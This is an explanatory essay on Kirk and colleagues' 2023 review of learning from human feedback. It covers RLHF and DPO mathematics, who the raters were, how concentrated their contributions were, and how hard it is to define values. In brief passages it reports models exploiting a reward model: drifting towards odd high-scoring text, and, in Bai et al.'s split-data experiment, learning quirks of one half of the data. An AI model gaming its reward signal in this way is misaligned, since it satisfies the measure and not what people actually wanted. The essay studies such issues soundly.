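# Kirk et al.'s 2023 review of feedback learning and whose preferences language models are trained on

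## Learning from human feedback before 2023, and how the review surveyed it

*The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (2023) is a literature review by Hannah Rose Kirk, Andrew Bean, Bertie Vidgen, Paul Röttger and Scott Hale. Röttger was at Bocconi University and the others were at the University of Oxford. They posted the review on arXiv in October 2023 and presented it that December in Singapore at EMNLP, a large conference on natural language processing. It covers 95 papers on feedback learning, meaning any method that changes a language model's behaviour using people's judgements of text, or stand-ins for those judgements. They examined why researchers collect this feedback, what researchers mean by "preferences" and "values", how they gather the judgements, and from whom. They concluded that researchers often treated human preferences as stable, universal and objective,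 while relying on a small and unrepresentative group of people for them.

A language model is first trained on a vast amount of writing from the internet to predict the next piece of text. At that stage it continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; last revised September 2026), a textbook, gives an example. Given "The president of the united states in 2006 was", a Meta model without further training produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties. A model with further training gave the name and the dates of the presidency, then stopped. Much of that further training depends on someone deciding what a better answer looks like.

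### From comparisons to a trained model

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Kirk and colleagues describe in four steps. OpenAI's 2022 paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* presents InstructGPT, a useful example of these steps because OpenAI trained the first ChatGPT with nearly the same method.

The recipe begins with a model that developers can use raw, steer with a prompt, or train to imitate answers that people have written. Ouyang and colleagues trained theirs to imitate, using about 13,000 prompts. Their raters (people who judge or write outputs for training or testing) wrote the answers for the model to imitate. Raters also made up many of the prompts, and the rest came from customers trying early versions of the model on an OpenAI test page, up to 200 prompts per customer. The prompts for the last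 step, reinforcement learning, came only from customers. More than 96 per cent of the data was in English.

Next, the model produces several answers to one prompt and raters rank them. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. The rankings depend on who the raters are (here, about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test) and on their instructions. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to infer what the writer of the prompt had intended, and acknowledged that a rater might guess wrong. They also had to decide what raters should do when a user requests something harmful. They put helpfulness first for the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluation, because that was what they "really care about". The same answer could therefore win a comparison in training and lose it in the evaluation,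 even if nobody's preferences had changed.

In the third step, developers train a reward model: a second model, usually a copy of the first with its output layer replaced, that gives any answer a single score. The link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

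Equal scores mean a 50 per cent chance that a rater picks A. A lead of one point means 73 per cent and a lead of two points 88 per cent. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

$$L = -\,\text{average of } \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

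over all pairs, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer that won and $y_l$ the one that lost. The loss is small when the winner scores well above the loser and large when the order is wrong.

This formula has no term for the rater. Suppose 70 out of 100 raters firmly prefer answer A to answer B, and the other 30 firmly prefer B. A reward model that fits those choices exactly gives A a lead of $\ln(70/30)$, or about 0.85. It would give A the same lead if all 100 raters were wavering and each picked A seven times in ten. Developers choose to pool everyone's comparisons into one dataset, though papers seldom present this as a decision.

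Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score well. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (usually one called PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximise is

$$\text{average of } r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the starting model, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first has drifted from the second. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a rough proxy. Without it, the language model tends to drift towards odd text that scores highly and that nobody would like. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier project that trained models on pairwise choices between summaries, used the same penalty. Ouyang and colleagues added a further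 term that rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well, since RLHF had lowered its results on some standard language tests.

People also choose the size of $\beta$, which affects how much the trained model reflects the 30 raters in the minority. The objective has an exact best solution, in which the probability of each answer is its starting probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled. If the starting model was equally likely to give A or B, and $\beta$ is 1, the trained model gives them in the ratio 7 to 3, just as the raters split. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the ratio is about 4,800 to 1. Real training does not reach this optimum, but with a weak penalty it pushes the model towards almost always giving the answer that 70 per cent of raters preferred.

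The raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, even though GPT-3 had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure fitted the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their raters and themselves, rather than to human values more broadly.

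### How Kirk and colleagues built their corpus

To see how widely the rest of the field worked this way, Kirk and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, which holds the main conference papers in natural language processing, and the computation-and-language section of arXiv. They kept papers whose titles contained at least two words from a list that included "alignment", "human", "value", "feedback", "preferences", "harm" and "honest". The search, which stopped at 17 February 2023, returned 187 matches, or 175 without duplicates.

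Two of the authors then read each abstract and introduction. They kept papers that sought to fit an AI system to human preferences or values, dealt mainly with language, and contained experiments, data or models. They excluded opinion pieces and policy frameworks. As a check, both readers judged the same 70 papers, agreed on 82 per cent of them, and then refined the criteria. The screening left 57 papers. They followed up 72 works from those papers' references and added another 38 papers.

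The 82 per cent agreement concerns only whether a paper belonged in the review. It is also not corrected for chance. If each reader had accepted about a third of the papers at random, which is roughly the final rate, they would have agreed on about 56 per cent. Kirk and colleagues give no comparable figure for their later judgements about each paper's content, for which they relied on a shared form and frequent discussion.

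Of the 95 papers, 14 mainly test models, 9 predict people's values or preferences from sources such as social media, and 72 train models. The review concentrates on the last group, which it splits into 22 papers from before large language models and 50 that use them. The dividing line is around 2018, when BERT and ELMo appeared.

The form, or code book, had conceptual fields for whether a paper discussed preferences or values, how it defined them, whether it treated them as universal or dependent on culture, and how much freedom it gave raters to interpret words like "helpful". Other fields recorded how many people gave feedback, who they were and whether the paper documented them. The rest covered the data, the training method, the authors' employers, the release of data and models, and peer review. Eighteen of the 22 older papers had passed peer review, compared with 21 of the 50 newer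 ones, many of which came from company laboratories.

Searching titles for keywords misses relevant papers. The paper on LaMDA, Google's chatbot, has none of the keywords in its title, and neither does DeepMind's paper on teaching models to support answers with quotations. Both are in the review, so they must have been found through other papers' references, a method that works well for famous papers but badly for obscure ones. Kirk and colleagues list other gaps. They read only papers in English, left out blogs and forums where much of the argument about alignment takes place, and set aside the separate literature on fairness and bias. They also excluded work on games and simulated robots, which is where RLHF began. They had trouble defining the topic's boundary, and at first classified two very similar translation papers differently because translation quality depends partly on accuracy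 and partly on taste. These limitations don't undermine the review as a description of the best-known work up to early 2023, but it is weaker evidence about the field as a whole and no evidence about companies' unpublished work.

### Feedback without the humans, 2014–2019

None of the 22 older papers set out to align a model with human values, which shows how recent the talk of values is. They aimed to improve machine translation and dialogue, and used "preferences" to mean such things as word order, formality, or a translation that kept the original author's personality. Some aimed at personalisation, for instance in online shopping or financial advice. Most assumed that preferences were widely shared and stable. Two papers on translation acknowledged that human feedback is noisy but still tried to extract one unified preference from it.

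Few of these researchers asked people for direct judgements, because doing so was slow and expensive. Some inferred feedback from a conversation's sentiment or the length of its replies. Others wrote rules for good dialogue and scored the system against them. A common approach was to simulate human feedback by using existing translations, such as those of TED talks or European Parliament speeches, and counting an output as good if it resembled the reference translation. When people did give direct feedback, it was often a yes or no, or a report that a search had succeeded.

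Kirk and colleagues regard the later shift to direct human feedback as an improvement over simulations and automatic metrics. But the shift also made the choice of people matter in a new way, because a simulated user has no nationality or politics beyond what is already in the reference text.

### Other routes by early 2023

RLHF was prominent among the 50 newer papers, but far from universal. Some teams trained a reward model but, instead of using reinforcement learning, had the language model write several answers and kept the one with the highest score. In a few studies, this matched or beat full RLHF. Others did without comparisons and took the reward from an automatic metric, a classifier for toxic or immoral text, or a list of politically loaded words. Human judgement still influenced these rewards through the choice of metric or the labels used to train the classifier.

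Another option was to fine-tune models directly on feedback. One group trained a dialogue model on 133 million pairs of online comments, using the reactions of social media users who did not know they were acting as raters. Korbak and colleagues argued that feedback should be used earlier, during the initial training on raw text, and found this more robust than correcting a finished model. Researchers at Anthropic showed that a 4,600-word prompt of ideal conversations they had written could replace fine-tuning when data was scarce.

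Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from December 2022, went furthest in replacing raters. Anthropic wrote a list of principles, called the constitution. In the first phase, a model answers a prompt, criticises its answer against one principle, and rewrites it. After several rounds, the final version becomes training data. In the second phase, a model reads two answers and a principle and picks the better answer. These choices replace human comparisons in training the reward model. (The review twice credits the constitution to an earlier Anthropic paper with the same lead author, though its reference list includes the right one.) The method needs far fewer human labels, but, as *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) points out, the model's behaviour then depends on the quality of the principles, and so on the few people who write them.

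### Training in 2026

Three months after the review's cut-off, Rafailov and colleagues published direct preference optimisation, or DPO. Kirk and colleagues could only mention it among their limitations, as something that might change the field. It has since become a standard alternative to RLHF for models with downloadable weights. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives it from the objective above. Because the best solution multiplies each starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, one can turn the equation round and write the reward in terms of the model itself:

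$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer, depends only on the prompt. It therefore cancels when one subtracts the score of one answer from that of another. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the DPO loss, which *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) states in an equivalent form:

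$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\text{average of } \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Developers can minimise the DPO loss directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. This makes training simpler, but someone still has to judge the pairs. The loss has no term for who judged them, so DPO still pools different people's preferences.

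The other large change is that much of the training signal no longer comes from people's preferences. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes current practice as a mixture of RLHF, DPO, training on the best of several samples, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or code runs. AI feedback has also spread, largely because it is cheaper than human feedback. Lambert estimates that a single human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and that one from a leading model costs less than a cent. Where no program can check the result, models now also write rubrics (lists of criteria for a particular prompt) and grade answers against them.

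People still write the constitutions and specifications, create most of the benchmarks and reference answers, and work on problems at the edge of what models can do. Human raters also still compare responses. Lambert reports that leading laboratories treat these comparisons as a competitive advantage, although academic studies often find AI judgements about as good. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data is consistent but systematically distorted. This rule covers errors in the data, not whether the raters resemble the people who use the model. The mix of human and AI judgements used in today's leading models is not public. By Lambert's count, no open model has yet come with its full human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it.

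## Whose feedback trained the models in the survey

Almost all of the 50 papers on large language models relied on crowdworkers, people who do small paid jobs online. Researchers recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), the freelancing site Upwork, or the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI. At least 13 of the papers also relied on their own authors, who wrote model conversations, drew up a constitution, chose topics and ethical dilemmas, built benchmarks or judged the final results. For one paper on learning from written comments, two authors supplied the feedback and two others did the human evaluation. Authors also write the instructions for raters, even when they rate nothing themselves.

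The fifth and last challenge Kirk and colleagues raise is that crowdworkers and social media users are "neither representative nor sufficient". They argue that raters have to use judgement whatever their instructions, so the outcome depends on who the raters are. In most papers, they write, fewer than 100 people guided or evaluated the model, and some evaluations used fewer than 25. They call this the "tyranny of the crowdworker", a phrase from an earlier 2023 paper that four of the five co-wrote. Outsiders could seldom check the work. Only nine of the 50 papers documented their raters well, for example with a demographic breakdown. Many had not clearly passed peer review, and most released no model or only paid access to one.

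The figure of fewer than 100 people is hard to verify. Kirk and colleagues cite only eight papers for it, and they say most papers do not document their workforce. One of the eight exceeds the figure, since 143 people answered its demographic survey. It is safer to say that small pools were common among the best-known papers that gave a number.

### A few people, most of the data

The paper with 143 respondents is also the source of the review's figure that 20 people contributed 80 per cent of the feedback. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe how Anthropic trained an early assistant. They first invited a general pool of MTurk workers to chat with the model and pick the better of two replies. They then identified the most prolific workers, roughly 20 people who had produced about 80 per cent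 of the data, and read their conversations. Those who wrote with variety and sophistication joined a "select" group, which grew to around 30 people after Anthropic added freelancers from Upwork.

So the figure is accurate, but it describes the moment when Anthropic chose its select workers. Bai and colleagues don't report each worker's final share. The data probably stayed concentrated, because the select group regularly received the high-priority tasks. Within that group, the half who came from MTurk supplied 80 to 85 per cent of the comparisons in a given week. Bai and colleagues attribute this partly to pay. MTurk workers were paid by the task and Upwork freelancers by the hour, so the MTurk workers took on more tasks and finished conversations faster, and the model learned more from their preferences.

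The wider pool mostly worked on a different task, provoking the model into harmful replies and picking the worse of each pair. So more people probably shaped what the model learned about harm than what it learned about helpfulness.

The review describes its other example accurately. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions with references. They hired 56 contractors, and the top five provided around half of the data. They report that demonstrating a search took 15 minutes on average and comparing two answers took 10, so half of the data would have taken about 2,600 hours, or some 500 hours for each of the five. Few people will work that long on a temporary contract, and those who do have a large influence on the model.

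A formula from survey statistics gives a sense of how much a pool shrinks when a few people do most of the work. If $s_k$ is the share of the data that comes from rater $k$, the effective number of raters is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_k s_k^2}$$

WebGPT had 56 contractors, but their average opinion would be about as reliable as that of at most 18 equally active people, assuming that most of the variation lies between people.

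How much that matters depends on the task. About 98 per cent of WebGPT's comparisons used questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and the contractors mainly judged whether references supported the claims in an answer. Five careful people can do that reasonably well. Letting a similar number decide which reply is more harmful is harder to defend, and Kirk and colleagues are concerned about ethically ambiguous cases of this kind.

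### How heavy contributors can reverse a ranking

A hypothetical example shows what concentration can do. Suppose 100 people compare answers A and B many times over. Twenty of them supply 80 per cent of the comparisons and prefer A 70 per cent of the time. The other 80 people supply the remaining 20 per cent and prefer A only 30 per cent of the time. In the pooled data, A wins

$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.62$$

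of the comparisons. A reward model that fits these data gives A a lead of $\ln(0.62/0.38)$, or $+0.49$. If each person counts equally instead, A wins

$$0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.38$$

and the gap becomes $-0.49$. The ranking flips, although nobody has changed their mind. With a weak penalty, reinforcement learning on the pooled data would then push the model towards almost always giving A.

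Each of the 20 heavy contributors has 16 times as much influence as each of the others. To give everyone the same weight, a developer can divide each comparison's contribution to the training loss by the number of comparisons that its rater made:

$$L = -\sum_i \frac{1}{n_{k(i)}} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r(x_i, y_{l,i})\big)$$

Here $k(i)$ is the person who made comparison $i$, and $n_{k(i)}$ is how many comparisons that person made. The change is easy to program, but it requires a record of who made each comparison.

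The reversal also depends on the heavy contributors having different tastes from everyone else. If both groups preferred A equally often, who did most of the work wouldn't matter on average. In the example, A wins as soon as the 20 supply more than half of the data. The concentration that Bai et al. and Nakano et al. report in their data shows that a reversal was possible, but not that one occurred.

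### American, aged 25 to 34, with a Master's degree?

Kirk and colleagues write, without citing a source, that the raters were "overwhelmingly" US-based, English-speaking crowdworkers aged 25 to 34 with Master's degrees. Three of the nine well-documented papers have tables that can be used to check this: the InstructGPT paper, Bai and colleagues' paper, and a DeepMind paper on the chatbot Sparrow, by Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*.

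| | InstructGPT (19 people) | Anthropic, general pool (115) | Anthropic, select group (28) | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 17% American, 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi | US | US for the MTurk half | All UK residents |
| Aged 25–34 | 47% | 25% | 39% | 37% |
| Graduate degree of any kind | 37% | 10% | 14% | 34% |

The description fits none of these groups. Anthropic's MTurk workers were based in the United States, but their largest age group was 35 to 44. InstructGPT's raters were young, and more of them were Filipino or Bangladeshi than American. The survey asked about nationality, so some may have lived in other countries. None of Sparrow's raters lived in the United States. People aged 25 to 34 were the largest age group for InstructGPT and Sparrow but a majority in neither, and graduates with a Master's were a minority in every group. An earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to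 summarize from human feedback*, comes closer on nationality because its 21 survey respondents were more likely to be white and American. The six other well-documented papers might match the description better, but these exceptions include some of the most influential work in the review.

The review's sentence about Master's degrees may come from misreading an MTurk status as a degree. Bai and colleagues recruited "master-qualified US-based MTurk workers", and "Master" is a status that Amazon gives to MTurk workers with a strong record on the site. The 115 people in Anthropic's general pool were recruited from workers with this status, but only 12 reported a graduate or professional degree, and 40 had no college degree. This explanation is a guess, and the InstructGPT survey, in which 37 per cent held a Master's, could also have contributed.

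The broader point that the raters were a narrow group still holds. All of these projects drew on few countries and worked almost entirely in English. Most raters had a degree, and about four in five of Sparrow's raters and of Anthropic's general pool were white. But the pools differed a good deal because each laboratory recruited in its own way, so no single typical rater represents them all.

Some of the narrowness was deliberate. Anthropic tried MTurk workers from outside the United States and found their data considerably worse, though it relied on spot-checks, not a systematic study. Glaese and colleagues limited Sparrow's participants to native English speakers in the UK with at least an undergraduate degree, and used data only from those who passed at least 75 per cent of the comprehension checks. OpenAI screened InstructGPT's candidates partly by how often they ranked answers as its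 researchers did, with a soft cut-off at 75 per cent agreement. This screening removes careless people, but it can also remove careful people who disagree with the researchers. OpenAI did want a team that could recognise sensitive content about many different groups, but the law barred it from hiring contractors by demographic criteria, so it asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt comfortable judging.

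### Did the raters make the models biased?

Kirk and colleagues also write that reliance on this workforce "has been shown to introduce political and religious biases" in models. They cite *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, a 2022 paper by Perez and colleagues at Anthropic, but list it in their appendix among the papers that evaluate existing models. Such an evaluation can show that models trained with RLHF express particular political or religious views, but not that the views came from the raters.

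The model's opinions could also have come from several other sources. A model absorbs opinions from internet text before any rater sees its answers. The instructions may favour one kind of reply, the prompts may leave out some topics, and reinforcement learning may exaggerate a slight tendency in the reward model. To isolate the raters' effect, researchers would have to train the same model on feedback from different groups and keep everything else the same. Raters plausibly pass on their views, since the reward model learns to predict their choices, but the cited evidence doesn't establish that they do.

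OpenAI and Anthropic surveyed their raters anonymously, which protected the raters but also meant that nobody could link a rater's age or nationality to the comparisons they made. Only 19 of InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors replied to OpenAI's survey. The tables describe only the raters who responded, and they don't show who did most of the rating or whether, for example, Filipino and American raters preferred different answers.

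### Proposed remedies

The simplest remedy Kirk and colleagues propose is to attach a pseudonymous ID to every piece of feedback. Researchers can then see how much each person contributed, reweight the data as in the example above, and study disagreement instead of averaging it away. IDs alone do not show whether the people missing from the data are old, poor or foreign, so Kirk and colleagues also recommend a data statement, which Bender and Friedman proposed in 2018 as a standard description of the people behind a dataset. They add that the statement should include only as much detail as privacy allows. This limit matters for Anthropic's select group of 28, which had one Black member and one Hispanic member, whom colleagues could identify from very little further detail.

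Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes the weighting an explicit decision. A model learns to predict how each rater would judge a text. The developer then specifies which groups should sit on a jury and in what proportions, and the jurors' predicted judgements determine the result. In the example above, a jury that mirrors the 100 raters would give A 38 per cent of its votes, while one drawn half from the heavy contributors and half from the rest would give A 50 per cent. Developers can compare such outcomes beforehand, but they still have to choose the jury, and whether it should mirror the public at all is a separate dispute.

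Reweighting Sparrow's data cannot add the views of people who were never in the pool, such as Nigerians in Nigeria. Kirk and colleagues therefore also call for samples that better represent the population in question. Ouyang and colleagues' legal difficulty suggests that this is easier for researchers who recruit study participants than for companies that hire contractors. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* had already argued in 2020 that, where people may disagree about what a model should do, the raters should include members of the groups it affects.

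Participatory design goes further by having the people a system affects help decide what it should do and what counts as harm, before anyone collects ratings. It is the only remedy that addresses the researchers' own influence on the process, since even a perfectly representative panel would still be answering questions someone else had written. It is also the least specific remedy, and Kirk and colleagues do not explain how a lab would turn the results into training data.

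### Documentation since the review

The review's counts cover work up to February 2023. A later and much larger audit, *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), covers human annotation in language research generally, not just feedback learning. It examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 in the main conferences and journal of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a language model, extracted the details from the papers. On a test set of 72 tasks, it agreed with the researchers' final labels about as well as two human readers agreed with each other.

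Papers reported how they recruited people for 90 per cent of the tasks and how much those people annotated for 86 per cent. They reported language proficiency for only 24 per cent and training for 19 per cent, and often left out demographics and pay. This helps to explain why only nine out of 50 papers, by Kirk and colleagues' count, document their raters well, although nearly all name their recruitment platform. Papers on subjective topics such as hate speech, where a rater's background matters most, were not systematically better documented overall.

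Reporting improved steadily from 2018 to 2021 and more slowly after 2022, when the association introduced a checklist covering these details. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence that the checklist immediately and substantially improved reporting. Papers that used people to evaluate models gave less detail throughout than papers that used them to build datasets. The true rates may be lower, because the search favoured papers that mention annotation in the title or abstract. The audit also leaves out reports that companies publish only on their own or as preprints, which include much of the work on feedback learning. Kunilovskaya and colleagues ask researchers who use AI raters, which now do part of this work, to report the exact model and version, the prompts, and how they checked the results.

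## Why preferences and values are hard to specify and measure

Even a large and varied group of raters needs to know what to judge. Four of the five challenges Kirk and colleagues identify are about this problem: which values to aim for, what "preference" and "value" mean, how far a model can generalise from limited feedback, and how to turn an idea like "good" into a rating.

### Values that win assent because they are vague

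Several laboratories have tried to make their models helpful, honest and harmless. Kirk and colleagues argue that these aims draw few objections because nobody has defined them precisely. They call such words "empty signifiers", a term they take from the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss and the political theorist Ernesto Laclau. People view an empty signifier favourably but give it different meanings. For example, two people may both want a harmless assistant, but one wants it to refuse questions about abortion pills and the other thinks refusing them is harmful.

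*The Empty Signifier Problem*, a companion paper by Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), applies the argument to the term "alignment". Researchers have used the word to mean matching a system to people's standards, wants, intentions, ideal preferences or norms of conversation. It can stay vague until developers collect data, when they must decide which behaviours matter and write a question for raters, and so choose one meaning over others. Kirk and colleagues worry that the meanings favoured by American companies and crowdworkers will be mistaken for universal ones.

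Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Training on both kinds of data largely solved this, and larger models were less sensitive to the mix. A model can therefore learn both aims, but even if people agree on how to define them, someone still has to decide which takes priority when a request brings them into conflict.

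The companion paper concedes that the argument is weaker for extreme cases. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) cites a comparison of eight countries by Jiang and colleagues. People's views of sexually explicit language varied strongly between countries, but people in all eight saw support for mass murder or human trafficking as very harmful. The term "harmless" is therefore not literally empty, because nearly everyone accepts part of its meaning, though much of the rest is disputed.

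### Law, and personalisation within limits

Kirk and colleagues favour drawing on human rights law as one remedy, because legal systems have long experience of turning abstract values into decisions. They also think it is dangerous for small independent groups to make moral judgements that affect whole societies. But law gives the least guidance on the questions where people disagree most. For instance, human rights declarations protect the right to life without settling what that means for abortion.

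Their other remedy is to let models adapt to each user within limits. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, propose three tiers of rules:

- **Legal restrictions.** The company that supplies the model must block content that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist material or threats of violence.
- **Company rules.** That company, or another that builds an app on the model, may add its own rules. It might require several viewpoints on whether to legalise cannabis.
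- **User choices.** Users decide the rest. They might choose a rude or sarcastic assistant, but not a racist one.

Nobody can override a rule from a higher tier. With these tiers, developers would not need to find one tone or political outlook that suits everyone. However, companies in the middle tier would make many of the hardest decisions, and Kirk and colleagues leave open what principles they should use. They suggest that a model's political views might vary within the limits of liberal democratic values. In a country whose laws do not reflect those values, a company would have to set that limit.

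The scheme is also hard to enforce on downloadable models, which anyone with enough skill and computing power can modify. Even within the limits, a model that adapts to its user's opinions needs a good deal of personal data, and it may reinforce that person's biases and add to political polarisation.

### What counts as a preference or a value

People usually think of values as stronger than preferences and closer to guiding principles, but the research literature is less consistent. Kirk and colleagues found "preference" used for practical usefulness, taste in style and principles of behaviour. They found "value" used for worth, either in itself or as a means to something else, for socially acceptable behaviour, and for making decisions that are unlikely to cause harm. The definitions overlap because usefulness appears in both sets, and a principle of behaviour sounds more like a value than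 a preference.

The difference between preferences and values matters because users may mind more when a model conflicts with their values than when it misjudges their taste in prose. It also affects whose judgement a developer needs. A summary's accuracy is much less a matter of taste than the pleasantness of its tone, but "better summary" covers both.

Ordinary comparison data doesn't show the distinction. One rater may reject an answer because it is long-winded and another because they find it immoral, but the data records only which answer each rater preferred. The companion paper notes that asking only which answer is better loses the reason for the choice and may encourage raters to take shortcuts, such as judging by length. Asking raters about specific qualities separately recovers some of these reasons, but may miss qualities that nobody thought to list.

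This is the least developed of the four challenges. Kirk and colleagues ask for clearer definitions without proposing any, and they do not show that loose terminology has made a model worse. They also had trouble applying the distinction when they sorted papers by whether their goal was socially desirable text or better performance, because "helpful, honest and harmless" belongs in both groups.

### Generalising from limited feedback

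Nobody can collect feedback on every possible request. A model trained to respond safely to Holocaust denial may also respond safely when the same claim is reworded. Kirk and colleagues point out that it will not necessarily respond safely to false claims about vaccines or a request for help making a bomb. A language model's behaviour may be less stable across situations than people's values, which are thought to stay fairly stable.

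Early results on how well feedback training generalizes were mixed. InstructGPT could follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, although both were rare in its training data. It often replied in English, however. Bai and colleagues showed how a model can learn the quirks of a limited dataset. They split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half, then trained a language model to score well with one reward model and used the other as a check. The two reward models broadly agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the language model was exploiting peculiarities of one half of the data.

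The order of feedback may also affect what a model learns. Reinforcement learning can settle on a solution that beats similar ones but is much worse than the best available, and early feedback can affect which solution it finds. Early feedback can also affect which data is collected later. Bai and colleagues updated their models roughly every week and gave the new versions to raters, so one week's choices influenced the answers that raters compared later. This improved the models, so such dependence is not always harmful. Kirk and colleagues cite no experiment that measures how much the order changes the result.

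The review also classifies its challenges inconsistently. The introduction lists two conceptual and three practical challenges, but the later discussion groups the first three as conceptual. Incomplete feedback is presumably the one that changed category. "Practical" seems the better label for it, because it would remain a problem even if everyone agreed on values.

### Turning "good" into a rating

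Even after a team has settled on its values, it must decide what to ask raters. Some summarisation projects asked how good a summary was, given its length. Kirk and colleagues argue that if "good" is subjective, projects should ask how good the summary is for a particular person. Some projects do ask raters to imagine what a user wanted, but raters may be poor judges of how other people would apply their own values.

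Kirk and colleagues also argue that raters often disagree even under detailed guidelines, and cite four projects as evidence. One of these projects is a poor example, because Bai and colleagues let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". The review quotes that phrase in its next sentence, and the companion paper lists the project among those that left terms undefined.

Raters for InstructGPT, another of the four, agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. Its developers called this quite high, but it is also a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement, since raters who chose between two answers by tossing a coin would agree half the time. OpenAI's own researchers had agreed about equally often when they compared summaries, so careless contractors are unlikely to be the main reason for the disagreement.

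Röttger and colleagues argue that whether disagreement among raters is a problem depends on what the data is for. A social media company that enforces a content policy needs what they call the prescriptive paradigm, in which raters apply the designers' rules and disagreement means that someone has made a mistake or that the rules are unclear. A researcher who studies how people perceive hate speech needs the descriptive paradigm, in which raters give their own views and disagreement is part of the result.

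They tested the difference by randomly dividing 60 people into three groups of 20, who all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. To correct for chance, they used Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

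| Instructions | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal view | 74% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition | 73% | 0.15 |

Raters who gave personal views agreed on 74 per cent of judgements, but judging by the reported figures, chance alone would have produced about 67 per cent. Detailed guidelines raised agreement sharply, while a short definition did not help. Low agreement is therefore avoidable, even on a subject as contested as hate speech. Still, a yes-or-no label is easier to standardise than a ranking of open-ended answers, and raters who apply the same rules can agree closely even if the rules are bad.

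Both paradigms have drawbacks. Detailed guidelines take expertise to write and time to learn; a whistleblower revealed in 2021 that Facebook's moderators worked from 300 pages of them. But outsiders can read the rules and object to them. Subjective ratings avoid imposing a single view, but a representative picture may require dozens or hundreds of raters for every item, and sincere differences of opinion can be hard to tell from mistakes. The worst choice is to leave the paradigm unspecified, because the data then reflects neither a consistent standard nor a proper survey of people's views. Kirk and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state which paradigm they are using.

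### What raters are there to do

Much of the review's criticism assumes that raters should represent the wider public. InstructGPT's developers did not claim that theirs did. They wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They acknowledged that raters and customers also influenced it, and did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences. But the developers wrote the instructions, settled difficult cases in a shared chat room, and selected raters partly for agreeing with them. Raters hired to apply a company's judgement can do that job well even if they differ from the public.

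Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider, in which case the designers can overrule them freely. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, meaning that their decision gives designers a reason to act even if the designers disagree. Authority depends on who the raters are, rather than on what they know or reveal. Coyne thinks raters could acquire it if they were a random or representative group and the company agreed to be guided by them, somewhat like a small legislature.

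Each role calls for a different process:

| | Extending designers' judgement | Evidence about facts | Evidence about a community's views | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to choose | People who judge as the designers would | People with relevant knowledge | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | A random, representative group |
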